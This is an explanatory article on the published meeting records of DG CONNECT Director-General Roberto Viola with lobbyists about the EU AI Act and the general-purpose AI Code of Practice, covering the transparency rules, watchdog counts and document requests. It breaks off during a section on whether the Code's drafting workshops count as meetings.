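# Roberto Viola's published meetings with lobbyists on the AI Act and the general-purpose AI Code of Practice

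## What is the meeting register, and what must it record?

Roberto Viola is Director-General of DG CONNECT (the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology), the European Commission's department for digital policy. He is its most senior civil servant, one level below the politically appointed Commissioner. Since December 2014, every Director-General has had to publish a list of meetings with interest representatives, the EU's term for companies, trade associations, civil-society groups and anyone else who tries to influence its policy or law. Viola's list is the meeting register. It is separate from the Transparency Register, but linked to it in several ways. The Transparency Register is an EU database in which organisations that lobby enter themselves, their budgets and their aims.

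The list is relevant to AI policy because DG CONNECT drafted the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and includes the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini.

### Viola, DG CONNECT and the AI Office

Viola trained as an electronic engineer. According to the European Commission's profile *Roberto Viola* (2025), he worked at the European Space Agency from 1985 to 1999 and then at AGCOM, the Italian media and telecoms regulator, which he managed as Secretary General from 2005 to 2012. He joined DG CONNECT in 2012 as Deputy Director-General and became Director-General on 1 September 2015. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Viola, fibra cruciale per Europa, regolamento Dna garantisce efficacia*, a news-agency report of 1 October 2026, still gives him that title.

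Those eleven years are a large part of why Viola interests lobbyists. He has run the department under four successive Commissioners responsible for digital policy, Günther Oettinger, Mariya Gabriel, Thierry Breton and Henna Virkkunen. A company that cultivates a Commissioner has to build a new relationship every few years. The technology industry took an early interest in his appointment. CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications firms, greeted him the day before he started with a press release, *Roberto Viola Begins New Assignment As Director-General* (2015). Viola also comments publicly on policy. Two months after the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal, *AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief* (Armangau, 2024) reported his view that the EU needed no additional AI regulation.

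The AI Office is part of Viola's department and adds enforcement to the department's drafting role. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, it can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their providers, apply sanctions and draw up codes of practice. That page lists six units and more than 125 staff. Virkkunen put the figure at more than 140, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, in a parliamentary answer reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

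### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

Most of the dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The dates for the Code of Practice, a voluntary text on how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act, come from Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Date | Event |
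|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 2021 to 2024 | Council and Parliament negotiate the text and add a chapter on general-purpose models |
| 12 July 2024 | The AI Act appears in the Official Journal |
| September 2024 | Drafting of the Code begins |
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions apply |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, without fines for their providers |
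| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk systems apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply |

The last two dates are new. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, or the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. The research service says the Council and Parliament adopted it on 29 May 2026, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, places the Parliament's vote in June and complains that the EU merely gave itself more time. The Omnibus also added a ninth banned practice, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material. That ban starts in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

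Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and missed the original deadline of May 2025. The Code is voluntary, but it matters in practice because the Commission points providers to it and, as of October 2026, had not requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models. A company that wanted lighter duties in practice therefore had good reason to try to influence the Code's wording. Andrews reported that a group of members of the European Parliament objected that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Parliament was not consulted on significant changes. Meeting lists are one of the few public means of checking who had access.

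### The rules of December 2014

The duty to publish began as a promise by Jean-Claude Juncker, who became Commission President in 2014. He wanted people to know "who has been to see who, and who has spoken to whom", according to EUbusiness' *Commission commits to enhanced transparency* (2014). Two decisions followed, one for Commissioners and their cabinets (their personal teams of political advisers) and one for Directors-General. Both applied from 1 December 2014, nine months before Viola took up his post.

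Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 25 November 2014* (2014), a Director-General had two weeks after each meeting to publish its date, its location, his or her own name, the name of the organisation or self-employed individual, and the subject. The rules covered only "bilateral" meetings, so it was unclear whether a round table with six companies counted. A department could withhold an entry if publishing it might harm, for instance, sensitive commercial information or the Union's economic policy. The rules did not require anyone to publish minutes. Commissioners were generally not allowed to meet organisations missing from the Transparency Register, but the decision on Directors-General contained no such restriction.

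The rules were narrowest in whom they covered. They applied only to Directors-General and heads of service, so deputy Directors-General, directors and heads of unit did not have to publish their meetings with lobbyists, however many they held. From the AI Act's proposal to its publication, Viola was therefore the only official in DG CONNECT with a standing duty to list such meetings. The Commissioner and the cabinet had their own duty, but the people who worked on the Act's articles day to day had none.

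Commission staff wrote notes on some meetings before the rules required it. One such note, the European Commission's *BTO Roberto Viola meeting with OPEN FIBER* (2021), is available through the German freedom-of-information platform FragDenStaat. It concerns an Italian broadband company, not AI, but it gives an idea of what existed behind the public entries. The meeting was held at Open Fiber's request on 18 November 2021, from 18.30 to 19.30, with a note-taker from one of the department's units. The note's conclusions list points that the Commission "acknowledged" or "confirmed", such as the importance of competition between networks for the spread of fibre in Italy. The public list had no field for a meeting's length or for who had requested it.

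### What changed in January 2025

On 4 December 2024 the Commission replaced its decision on Directors-General with *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024). Since 1 January 2025 the new rules have applied to all "staff holding management functions", including the Secretary-General, Directors-General, their deputies, directors and heads of unit. A separate decision, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024), covers Commissioners and their cabinets. According to Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, the earlier duty applied to around 400 people across the Commission and the extension added 1,100 more. In DG CONNECT, the heads of the AI Office's units now also publish their meetings under their own names, so a count of Viola's meetings after 2024 covers a smaller share of the department's published contacts than the "DG CONNECT" label on an entry might suggest.

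For Viola personally the extension changed nothing, since he was already on the list. What changed for him was the content of the duty. The European Commission's 2024 Decision sets out five facts for publication:

- **Date.** The day is enough. There is no field for the hour or the duration.
- **Location.** A city usually, though a video call can appear as "Virtual".
- **Official.** The name and now also the function of the manager who held the meeting.
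- **Interest representative.** The name or names of the organisations. The plural matters, because the new definition of a meeting drops the word "bilateral", and a gathering with several companies therefore falls within it.
- **Subject.** The "subject matter of the meeting", with no minimum level of detail.

The larger change is that managers must have minutes taken of every covered meeting and publish them as a single document, which repeats the five facts and adds the main points raised, the positions expressed and any conclusions. The minutes are due within the same two weeks as the entry. In principle, they let a reader learn what a company asked for, where the old list gave only the topic. How much they reveal depends on the official who writes them, since "main points" can be read broadly or narrowly. The Commission tried to standardise the minutes. When the journalist Alexander Fanta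 (2025), in *New rules regarding meetings with interest representatives*, asked for the internal papers behind the reform, the Commission released guidance for departments, a set of frequently asked questions and a template for minutes.

Managers may also no longer meet lobbyists who are absent from the Transparency Register if the register covers their type of organisation. The Transparency Register's *Commission adopts new transparency measures* (2024), a notice to lobbyists dated 12 December 2024, states that unregistered lobbyists cannot meet anyone from a Commissioner down to a head of unit. Covered meetings can no longer be withheld from publication, although a list of exemptions excludes some contacts from the rules altogether.

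The rules became more restrictive on one point, the naming of attendees. In 2014 the Commission could publish the names of individuals who attended for an organisation if they had clearly consented. The 2024 text removes that exception. It says the personal data of people acting for an interest representative "shall not be made public", and the same applies to Commission staff below management level. On the lobbying side, only self-employed individuals listed as such in the Transparency Register can be named. A reader can therefore see that a company attended, but not whether it sent its chief executive or a junior policy officer. A formal request for documents may not reveal this either. One requester complained to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, after the Commission refused to name the attendees of a meeting between a Commissioner's cabinet and the Tony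 Blair Institute in June 2024.

The 2014 Decision lapsed when its successor entered into force on 6 December 2024, but the successor's duties began only on 1 January 2025. Read literally, neither text obliged Viola to publish meetings held in the 26 days between, when the Code was being drafted. This gap was probably an oversight, and the Commission may well have kept publishing anyway. Neither decision sets a penalty for a missing or late entry.

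### Where the entries appear

Officials enter their meetings in an internal database called ATMOS, from which the Commission publishes them in the three places listed in its *Data Protection Notice*. The first is the department's website, in this case DG CONNECT's. The second is the organisation's entry in the Transparency Register, which lists all its published meetings with the Commission. The third is a dataset on data.europa.eu, the EU's open-data portal. Anyone can download it as an Excel or XML file, which makes the meetings easier to count and sort than on the web pages. The dataset contains the five facts but not the minutes, which appear only on the department's website.

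The Transparency Register's *List of meetings* (2019) for Atos, a French computing company, is an older example of such a list. It has 22 rows covering February 2015 to June 2019, and Viola appears in five of them. The subjects are brief, such as "Large data servers - high end computing" in June 2016 and "Euro HPC, Microprocessor initiative" in October 2018. The October 2018 entry appears twice with the same date, city (Vienna) and wording. This could be a duplicate or two conversations on one day, and the list doesn't show which, so the number of rows may not equal the number of meetings.

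A similar doubt arises when a Commissioner's team and the department both have an entry. The website LobbyFacts, which reuses the official data, has two entries for one organisation in Brussels on 28 November 2023, both with only "Telecommunications" as the subject. One names a member of Breton's cabinet and the other names Viola. If both entries record the same meeting, a count of Commission meetings would include it twice, though a count of Viola's meetings would still be correct.

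The heading of the Atos list also restricts it to meetings held under the company's "current ID number". An organisation that left the Transparency Register and returned under a new number would presumably show only its more recent meetings. Two rows are relevant to the naming rule. They record visits to President Juncker, and their subject lines name the visitor as Thierry Breton, who then ran Atos and later became the Commissioner in charge of digital policy. A visitor's name can therefore appear in the subject field, but readers cannot count on it.

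Entries stay on the department's web page for the Commission's five-year mandate, after which the Commission moves the published pages to a web archive. It keeps the underlying ATMOS data indefinitely to support that archive, but the data is password-protected and only authorised staff can access it. Viola has stayed in post across changes of Commission, so his meetings are split between lists. The present Commission took office on 1 December 2024, so his meetings from the years when the AI Act was proposed and negotiated are in the previous term's archived pages. Meetings from the first three months of drafting the Code, September to November 2024, are also in the old list, while those from December 2024 until the Code's publication in July 2025 are in the new one.

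## Who met Viola on the AI Act and the Code of Practice?

On 20 March 2019 Viola met the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies with its head office in Washington. The entry is reproduced in LobbyFacts' *ITI*, a page that collects the association's published meetings with senior Commission officials. It gives the location as Brussels and the department as DG CONNECT. Only Roberto Viola is listed under "Attending", with his title, which distinguishes his meetings from those of others in the Commission. The European Commission takes the organisation's name from the Transparency Register, so the official does not choose how it is written.

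The unusually full subject field begins with "AI incl draft ethics guidelines" and then lists five other topics: ePrivacy, the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law), cybersecurity, the next generation of the internet and US digital policy. An expert group set up by the Commission wrote the guidelines, publishing a draft in December 2018 and the final text on 8 April 2019. ITI met Viola, the head of the responsible department, 19 days before the final text was published. The entry does not show what ITI asked for or how much of the meeting was about AI.

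It also does not show which companies ITI was speaking for. ITI's registration lists no member organisations, so a reader has to look for ITI in companies' own entries. Meta's registration, in LobbyFacts' *Facebook ireland limited*, includes ITI among the company's memberships and sponsorships for 2023. An association may therefore have put a company's views to Viola even if the company had no AI meeting under its own name.

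### Sixteen meetings with four organisations

The count below covers Viola's own meetings with ITI, Meta, Microsoft and Deutsche Telekom. The data for the last two come from LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* and *Deutsche Telekom*. Four organisations are too few to estimate a total or percentage for his whole list. All four are business interests, and the count doesn't cover consumer or digital-rights groups, so it can't be used to tell whether those groups met him more or less often.

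| Organisation | Type | Entries counted up to | Viola's meetings | Subject names AI | Vague subject | Other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Trade association | January 2024 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | Company | February 2025 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | Company | May 2024 (from March 2022) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Deutsche Telekom | Company | February 2025 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| **These four** | | | **16** | **2** | **4** | **10** |

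A subject "names AI" if it contains "AI", "artificial intelligence", "general-purpose" or "Code of Practice". The last phrase can also refer to the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, as it does in several of Meta's entries for meetings with other officials. A subject is "vague" if it is broad enough to include AI but doesn't mention it, such as "Digital issues". The other ten meetings had more specific subjects, including cloud computing, platform regulation, 5G and quantum technology.

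The four pages have 29 rows for these 16 meetings, because 13 of them appear twice. LobbyFacts says such repeats occur when the Commission changes a detail after publication and the website registers a new meeting. The paired rows for Viola are identical in every visible field, so each pair counts as one meeting here. The total at the top of each page covers meetings with senior officials across the Commission, not just Viola. It is 221 on Microsoft's page and 451 on LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE*, the page for the employers' federation.

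### The meetings by date

Three more of Viola's meetings are known from requests for documents under the EU's freedom-of-information law. One was with OpenAI and appears in the files the Commission released to da Silva, in *Exchanges with OpenAI*. The other two were with Google. Felix Duffy of LobbyControl, a German transparency group, requested the papers on both, in *2022-09-12 Google Meeting* (2024) and *2023-06-26 Meeting with Google*.

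The table combines these three with the six entries that name AI or have a vague subject.

| Date | Organisation | Subject | Link to AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the proposal of April 2021** | | | | |
| 9 October 2018 | ITI | "Connect Initiatives: AI, cybersecurity, ePrivacy" | Named | LobbyFacts |
| 26 February 2019 | Deutsche Telekom and others | Opportunities for European industry leadership | Vague | LobbyFacts |
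| 20 March 2019 | ITI | AI, including the draft ethics guidelines, and five other topics | Named | LobbyFacts |
| **Negotiation, to mid-2024** | | | | |
| 9 July 2021 | Microsoft | "Ongoing digital files" | Vague | LobbyFacts |
| 12 September 2022 | Meta | "Metaverse/digital" | Vague | LobbyFacts |
| 12 September 2022 | Google | None in the request | Unknown | Duffy |
| 31 March 2023 | OpenAI | None in the file's title | Very likely | da Silva |
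| 26 June 2023 | Google | None in the request | Unknown | Duffy |
| 24 January 2024 | ITI | "Digital issues" | Vague | LobbyFacts |
| **Code and enforcement, from September 2024** | | | | |
| To February 2025 | Microsoft, Deutsche Telekom | No meetings with Viola | None | LobbyFacts, LobbyFacts |

Both entries that name AI predate the proposal for the AI Act. A two-year gap follows, during which Viola's department drafted the Act. ITI and Microsoft have no published meetings with him in that time, and Deutsche Telekom has one, in November 2020, on secure cloud services.

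### Vague subjects during the negotiation

Microsoft met Viola in July 2021, eleven weeks after the Commission proposed the Act. This was the company's only published meeting with him between the proposal and February 2025. The listed subject, "Ongoing digital files", may have included the Act, but the Digital Services Act (DSA), on online platforms and illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), on the market power of the largest platforms, were also under negotiation, and Microsoft had an interest in both.

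Viola's January 2024 meeting with ITI, listed as "Digital issues", is more likely to have covered AI. Negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act about six weeks earlier, and the final text was awaiting approval. ITI also met a Vice-President's cabinet in Brussels on the day it met Viola, and the listed subject of that meeting was "AI". ITI probably raised AI with Viola too, but this is an inference from the cabinet's entry, so his meeting stays in the vague column.

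It is unclear whether Viola discussed AI with Meta. The company's registration lists the AI Act first among the EU laws it follows, but none of the entries for its three counted meetings with Viola lists AI as a subject. His entry for a meeting with Meta in San Francisco on 23 June 2023 gives only "DSA", while Commissioner Breton's entry for Meta in the same city that day also lists the DMA and AI. Viola may have left AI out of his entry for the same meeting. The entries may equally be for different meetings, since Viola's indicates that other lobbyists took part and Breton's does not. The third meeting, in Brussels that October, was on the DSA and the DMA.

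The 2014 rules left open whether round tables had to be published, but Viola published at least some meetings with several organisations at once, including the one in San Francisco and two of Deutsche Telekom's seven.

### OpenAI and Google

All sixteen meetings counted here took place before minutes had to be published, so a reader who wants more than a subject line has to request the documents from the Commission.

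On 4 May 2023, da Silva requested every meeting report and all correspondence between OpenAI and DG CONNECT. The law gives the Commission 15 working days to reply, which it can extend by another 15. The Commission was still promising a reply in November, after da Silva had filed a confirmatory application, the formal appeal against a refusal or a failure to answer. The papers it eventually released include a "BTO" on a meeting between Viola and OpenAI on 31 March 2023. A BTO, or "back to office", is the Commission's term for the note an official writes after a meeting. Another file is a meeting request from OpenAI with the same date in its title, so the company appears to have asked for the meeting.

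AI was almost certainly the subject, given what OpenAI does and that two of the other released files are feedback to public consultations on AI rules. The company had released its GPT-4 model 17 days earlier, and the European Parliament was working out how the Act should treat general-purpose models. The release also contains notes on OpenAI meetings in April and June 2022 and on one in San Francisco, but their titles do not name Viola. He was in San Francisco in September 2022 and June 2023, but that does not show he attended the meeting there.

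The same reasoning does not work for Google, which had much at stake in the DSA and the DMA as well as in AI. Viola first met Google on the day he met Meta in San Francisco, and he met Google again three days after his next published meeting with Meta there. These dates suggest that he saw both companies on the same two trips, but they do not show what he discussed with Google. Duffy obtained some of the papers on the 2022 meeting. For the 2023 meeting, DG CONNECT missed its deadline of 22 January 2025 and told him that a reply was "about to come". Vranken's request, *Meeting Director-General Vioala and Anthropic*, concerns a meeting with Anthropic in February 2024.

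### The Code of Practice

None of the meetings in either table can be linked to the Code. Neither Microsoft nor Deutsche Telekom has a published meeting with Viola on any subject between September 2024, when experts began drafting the Code, and February 2025. ITI has none either, but its page is weak evidence for that period because it is based on a February 2024 registration and lists no meetings with any official after January 2024.

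This absence is less surprising given that companies could send comments to the experts who wrote the Code without going through the Director-General. The more sensitive months were probably the last ones before publication in July 2025, when the wording was close to final. Those months fall after the period counted here, as does the start of enforcement in August 2026. Any meeting Viola held with a lobbyist in that time should have published minutes, unless an exemption applied.

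## How have watchdogs used the record?

Campaign groups count the Commission's published meetings to compare industry's access with that of civil society, and they request documents about individual meetings. The published counts cover many officials, and none gives a figure for Viola alone. Several of the document requests concern his meetings.

### Counting meetings

The main count of meetings on the AI Act is in *Byte by byte*, which the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory released in November 2023. Negotiators were then arguing over how strictly the Act should treat foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The group found that senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 (87%) were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society, and one with academics and research institutes.

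It is hard to tell whose meetings these were, because Corporate Europe Observatory did not give the list of officials, the data source or the cut-off date for its Commission count. It explained its method only for a parallel count of meetings with members of the European Parliament. That count used data downloaded on 12 October 2023 and included meetings whose title or a related field mentioned AI in any language.

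"Senior Commission officials" would normally include Directors-General. But the study also says that Google had ten AI meetings with "European Commissioners and their cabinets", two fewer than civil society had in total. Civil society's twelve meetings are evidently the same twelve included in the count of 97, and the two totals are comparable only if they cover the same officials. The 97 may therefore include only meetings with Commissioners and their cabinets, and none of Viola's. Or the group may have described Google's meetings loosely and 

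included Directors-General after all.

Even if it did, a search for AI in the subject line would have found few of Viola's meetings. None of his 2023 entries for ITI, Meta, Microsoft or Deutsche Telekom mentions AI. Vague subject lines also mean that the Commission's total was probably higher than 97. They affect the 87% share less, unless officials describe meetings with companies more vaguely than those with civil society.

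Members of the European Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, two-thirds of them with industry and about one in ten with civil society. Civil society's share was about the same at the Commission (12%). The Parliament's industry share was lower than the Commission's, which reflects more meetings with academics, public bodies and organisations that the researchers could not classify. In the study's press release, *Big Tech's last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory called for restrictions on Big Tech's access to the EU institutions.

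### Integrity Watch EU

Transparency International EU, the Brussels office of the anti-corruption organisation, runs Integrity Watch EU, a free database of Commission meetings since November 2014. It combines meeting records from the EU's open-data portal with the Transparency Register, so readers can see a lobbyist's meetings next to its staff numbers and spending. The organisation warns that officials and lobbyists report all of this themselves, and it asks researchers to check findings against the official websites. The database's *Commission Meetings* page lists the host of each meeting, so in principle a reader could count one official's meetings.

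In April 2025, the database began to update automatically every day and added the managers below Director-General whom the new rules cover, according to Kergueno's *New data, more corporate access?* (2025). Kergueno counted 5,813 meetings since the Commission's new term began in December 2024, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous term. About 8% of them (492) related to digital policy. That figure includes enforcement of the Digital Services Act as well as the AI Act, so the number on AI alone must be smaller. The Commission had stopped sorting meetings by topic the year before, so any count by subject depends on how officials word their entries.

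Most of the increase in these totals since the previous term probably comes from the wider duty to publish, so it doesn't show that lobbying more than doubled. Comparing Viola's own entries over time would avoid this problem, because his duty to publish did not change. The database also lists each organisation separately, so if Viola held a round table with six companies, it would count as six meetings, whereas the Commission would count it as one.

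Trindade Pereira's *Who has the Commission had meetings with* broke the same 5,813 meetings down by type of lobbyist. Companies had nearly 37% of the meetings, trade and business associations almost 30%, and NGOs 16%. Kergueno's *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026) reported that a year later the total had reached 27,523 and the NGOs' share was still 16%. NGOs made up 27% of the organisations in the Transparency Register at the time, so they had fewer meetings than their numbers would suggest. Of more than 17,000 organisations, 500 accounted for 47% of all meetings.

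Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published another count in October 2025, covering the first half of that year, when the Code was in its last months of drafting. According to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission in that period. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that AI was the most lobbied topic and that Amazon met Commission officials most often. The study's most quoted figure, the industry's lobbying budget of €151 million a year, appears in Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). That figure comes from companies' declarations in the Transparency Register, not from meetings.

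| Count | Period | Meetings | Subject | Officials covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | 2023, cut-off unknown | 97 | AI | "Senior" officials; Directors-General uncertain |
| Kergueno | December 2024 to April 2025 | 5,813 | All, of which 492 digital | Commissioners, cabinets and managers |
| Digital Watch | January to June 2025 | 146 | All, large technology companies only | Commission officials |
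| Kergueno | December 2024 to April 2026 | 27,523 | All | Commissioners, cabinets and managers |

All four counts measure access. Kergueno writes that "access does not equal legislative impact", but argues that unbalanced access could still lead officials to cater to a few organisations. The watchdogs need documents to learn what a company asked for.

### From a meeting to a document request

Meeting entries help people request documents because they give an official, an organisation and a date. LobbyControl has used these details systematically. Its account on AsktheEU, a website for filing access-to-documents requests in public, lists eleven requests about meetings with Google between October 2023 and May 2024, each titled with the date of the meeting. By January 2026, the account page, *Lobby Control*, showed five requests as successful, three as partially successful and three as still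 unclassified. The titles do not mention Viola, but Duffy has filed separate requests about his meetings with Google.

Verheecke was just as precise in the request *Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act*, naming a Commission official, the French AI company the official had met, the date (1 March 2024) and the subject. The request succeeded.

Requests for documents are harder to write when the officials involved did not have to publish their meetings. In May 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory researcher Vranken (2023), in *Meetings on the AI Act*, asked for all papers on meetings about the Act between outside organisations and three units of DG CONNECT since the start of that year. He had no list of the units' meetings to choose from. When the department asked him to narrow the request, he replied that it was already "very targeted", limited it to external organisations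 and asked to receive papers as they were cleared. The Commission released a set of files only after he appealed in September.

Even a precise request can take a long time. When Duffy asked for the papers on Viola's September 2022 meeting with Google, the Commission would not start the response period until he had supplied a postal address, which took eleven days. DG CONNECT then sent him four notices of delay before releasing some of the papers.

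### The Anthropic request

On 28 February 2024, Viola met Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Politico reported the meeting on 1 March. Five days later, Vranken asked DG CONNECT for minutes and notes of the meeting, papers prepared for or exchanged at it, and correspondence about it.

The first deadline was 27 March. That day the department extended the deadline to 22 April because it had to consult other services. It then released a document with parts blacked out. Vranken accepted the redactions that protected personal data. Others protected Anthropic's commercial interests, which the department said disclosure could "undermine and seriously affect".

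Vranken filed a confirmatory application on 24 April. He argued that the department had largely copied the wording of the law without showing, as the EU's Court of Justice requires, how disclosure would harm the company. He also claimed an overriding public interest, and said the document covered a discussion between Viola and Clark about how to prevent misuse of Claude in the upcoming elections and how AI can be developed safely. He mentioned lobbying on the AI Act as a further reason for disclosure, but did not write that the document referred to the Act. The two men may well have discussed the Act, which was awaiting final approval when they met, but the application is not evidence that they did.

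The Secretariat-General, the Commission's central department, handles such appeals. It extended its deadline from 17 May to 10 June, then missed the new deadline. When Vranken asked for an update on 25 June, it cited a very high volume of requests and declined to give a date. He wrote again on 3 October, more than five months after the appeal, and pointed out that the European Ombudsman regards severe delays as maladministration.

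On 20 January 2026, Bram Vranken's list of requests on AsktheEU still showed this one as "Long overdue", with no activity after his October 2024 message. The Commission may have answered on paper, since it told Duffy that it sends decisions by registered mail or delivery service when it does not grant full access. However, it had emailed Vranken the redacted document.

It is unclear whether the meeting was on Viola's list. Vranken cited Politico's report of the meeting rather than a published entry, but this doesn't suggest that Viola left it out. Vranken wrote on 6 March, and the rules of the time gave Viola two weeks to publish the meeting, until 13 March. Any entry would now be among the archived pages of the previous Commission.

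### Viola's part in decisions on disclosure

Viola is also one of the officials who decide which documents the public can read. The Irish Times' *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* (2026) describes the newspaper's attempt to obtain letters that Meta, Google and Amazon sent to his Commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Viola refused the request on 6 May 2025, saying that release could "undermine their commercial interests". DG CONNECT had used the same exception for the Anthropic document.

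The newspaper appealed and received the letters a year after its original request. Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained in December 2024 that regulatory delays meant Europeans got AI technology later than others. Google's Kent Walker wanted to discuss the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and a letter on behalf of Amazon's chief executive expressed hope of contributing to AI development in Europe. The letters were fairly ordinary, and releasing them seems unlikely to have caused commercial harm. A Commission spokesman told The Irish Times that it releases documents in nearly 80% of cases.

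One refusal does not show that Viola routinely blocks disclosure, and this one concerned letters to Virkkunen, not records of Viola's own meetings. But the department he runs normally handles first requests for papers on his meetings. Only an appeal moves the decision outside that department, which makes the long delays in appeals more serious.

### The 2025 investigation of the Code

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation of how the Code was drafted, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the process and had used them to weaken the text. Very little of the evidence came from meeting records:

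| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Google complained about the drafting process in January 2025 | A private meeting with the Commission |
| Model providers had their own workshops | A reported list of invited organisations, and interviews |
| Other participants had little chance to speak | Interviews |
| Google and Microsoft asked for the same change in identical words | Confidential lobby papers |

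At the January meeting, Google objected that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. The two groups did not name the official who heard this. It may have been the trade Commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, who met Google that month. Bank successfully requested the papers on his meeting in *Commissioner Sefcovic's meeting with Google on 2025-01-30*, but only the month and the company link that meeting to the complaint. Google could have complained to many other people in the Commission, and there is no evidence that it was Viola.

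Nearly 400 organisations took part in drafting the Code, but the companies that develop general-purpose models were invited to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen of the companies on the reported list of invitees, nearly half, were from the US, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The other 350 or so organisations attended working-group meetings and plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online tool where participants could vote on which ones they wanted answered, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Interviewees said that participants could not unmute themselves or comment during meetings, and that they did not receive the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression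 group, said participants were told then that only minor changes were still possible.

Not everyone interviewed saw the separate workshops as unfair. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Commission had included civil society although the AI Act did not oblige it to. The providers would also have to carry out the Code's measures, which is a practical reason to meet them separately but does not explain why the other participants could not read the minutes.

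The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". In the quoted remarks, he did not deny that the provider workshops took place. His statement is accurate for the plenaries and written comments, which were open to everyone, but it is hard to reconcile with the workshops, since only providers were invited to them.

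The lobby papers are the best evidence of what companies wanted. Google and Microsoft both asked for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the risks that providers must assess to an optional list, and the third draft made that change. Corporate Europe Observatory took the identical wording as proof that the two companies had coordinated, though both may have copied it from a trade association. The third draft also softened several copyright duties that the companies had opposed. For example, it replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model with "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk. These changes are consistent with successful lobbying, but the experts' reasons for them are not public.

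Complaints about access continued in June 2025, when the opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access at the end of the process.

That month the two campaign groups also announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the commercial ties of two consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). No outcome appears to be public, and the complaint is not among the three ongoing AI inquiries that the Ombudsman listed in *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* (The Brussels Times).

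## Which contacts and conversations does the register leave out?

Viola's list covers only part of what the EU counts as lobbying. The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), the basis for the Transparency Register, also counts position papers, open letters, commissioned research, publicity campaigns and replies to consultations. Officials list only meetings, which the 2024 Decision defines as encounters that either side organises to discuss the making or implementation of EU policy. A letter or email to Viola therefore never appears on his list. A speech at an industry conference does not appear either, because the Commission considers public events already public.

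### Dinners, chance conversations and foreign governments

Article 3 of the Decision exempts "spontaneous" meetings and those "of a purely private or social character". A conversation with a lobbyist after a panel discussion would presumably count as spontaneous, even if it was about the AI Act. The European Ombudsman warns officials that lobbying also happens in casual encounters and social settings. ALTER-EU's *Who is meeting whom?*, a 2015 analysis by a coalition of transparency groups, raised a similar concern about side meetings at business summits such as the World Economic Forum.

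The rule is less clear for dinners, but the word "purely" suggests that a dinner arranged to discuss policy is not exempt. At least one other EU body, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), has published minutes of such a dinner, held on 28 January 2026 between its acting Secretary General and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer (EDPS, 2026). The minutes are a single sentence about parental controls for ChatGPT. The Commission's Decision does not bind the EDPS, so the minutes aren't evidence of how Viola treats such invitations.

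The exemption for foreign governments matters more for the Code. Euronews (2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 that the Code stifled innovation. If the US ambassador had said the same to Viola in person, his list would have left the meeting out, because the Decision exempts foreign authorities and their diplomatic missions. The stated reason is to protect the EU's international relations. A government loses the exemption if an intermediary, such as a lobbying firm, represents it. EU governments are exempt too.

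### Workshops on the Code

The Decision does not mention drafting workshops, so whether the provider workshops would count as meetings has to be inferred. They fit the basic definition because the Commission organised them and they concerned how to implement the AI Act, but two exemptions might apply.

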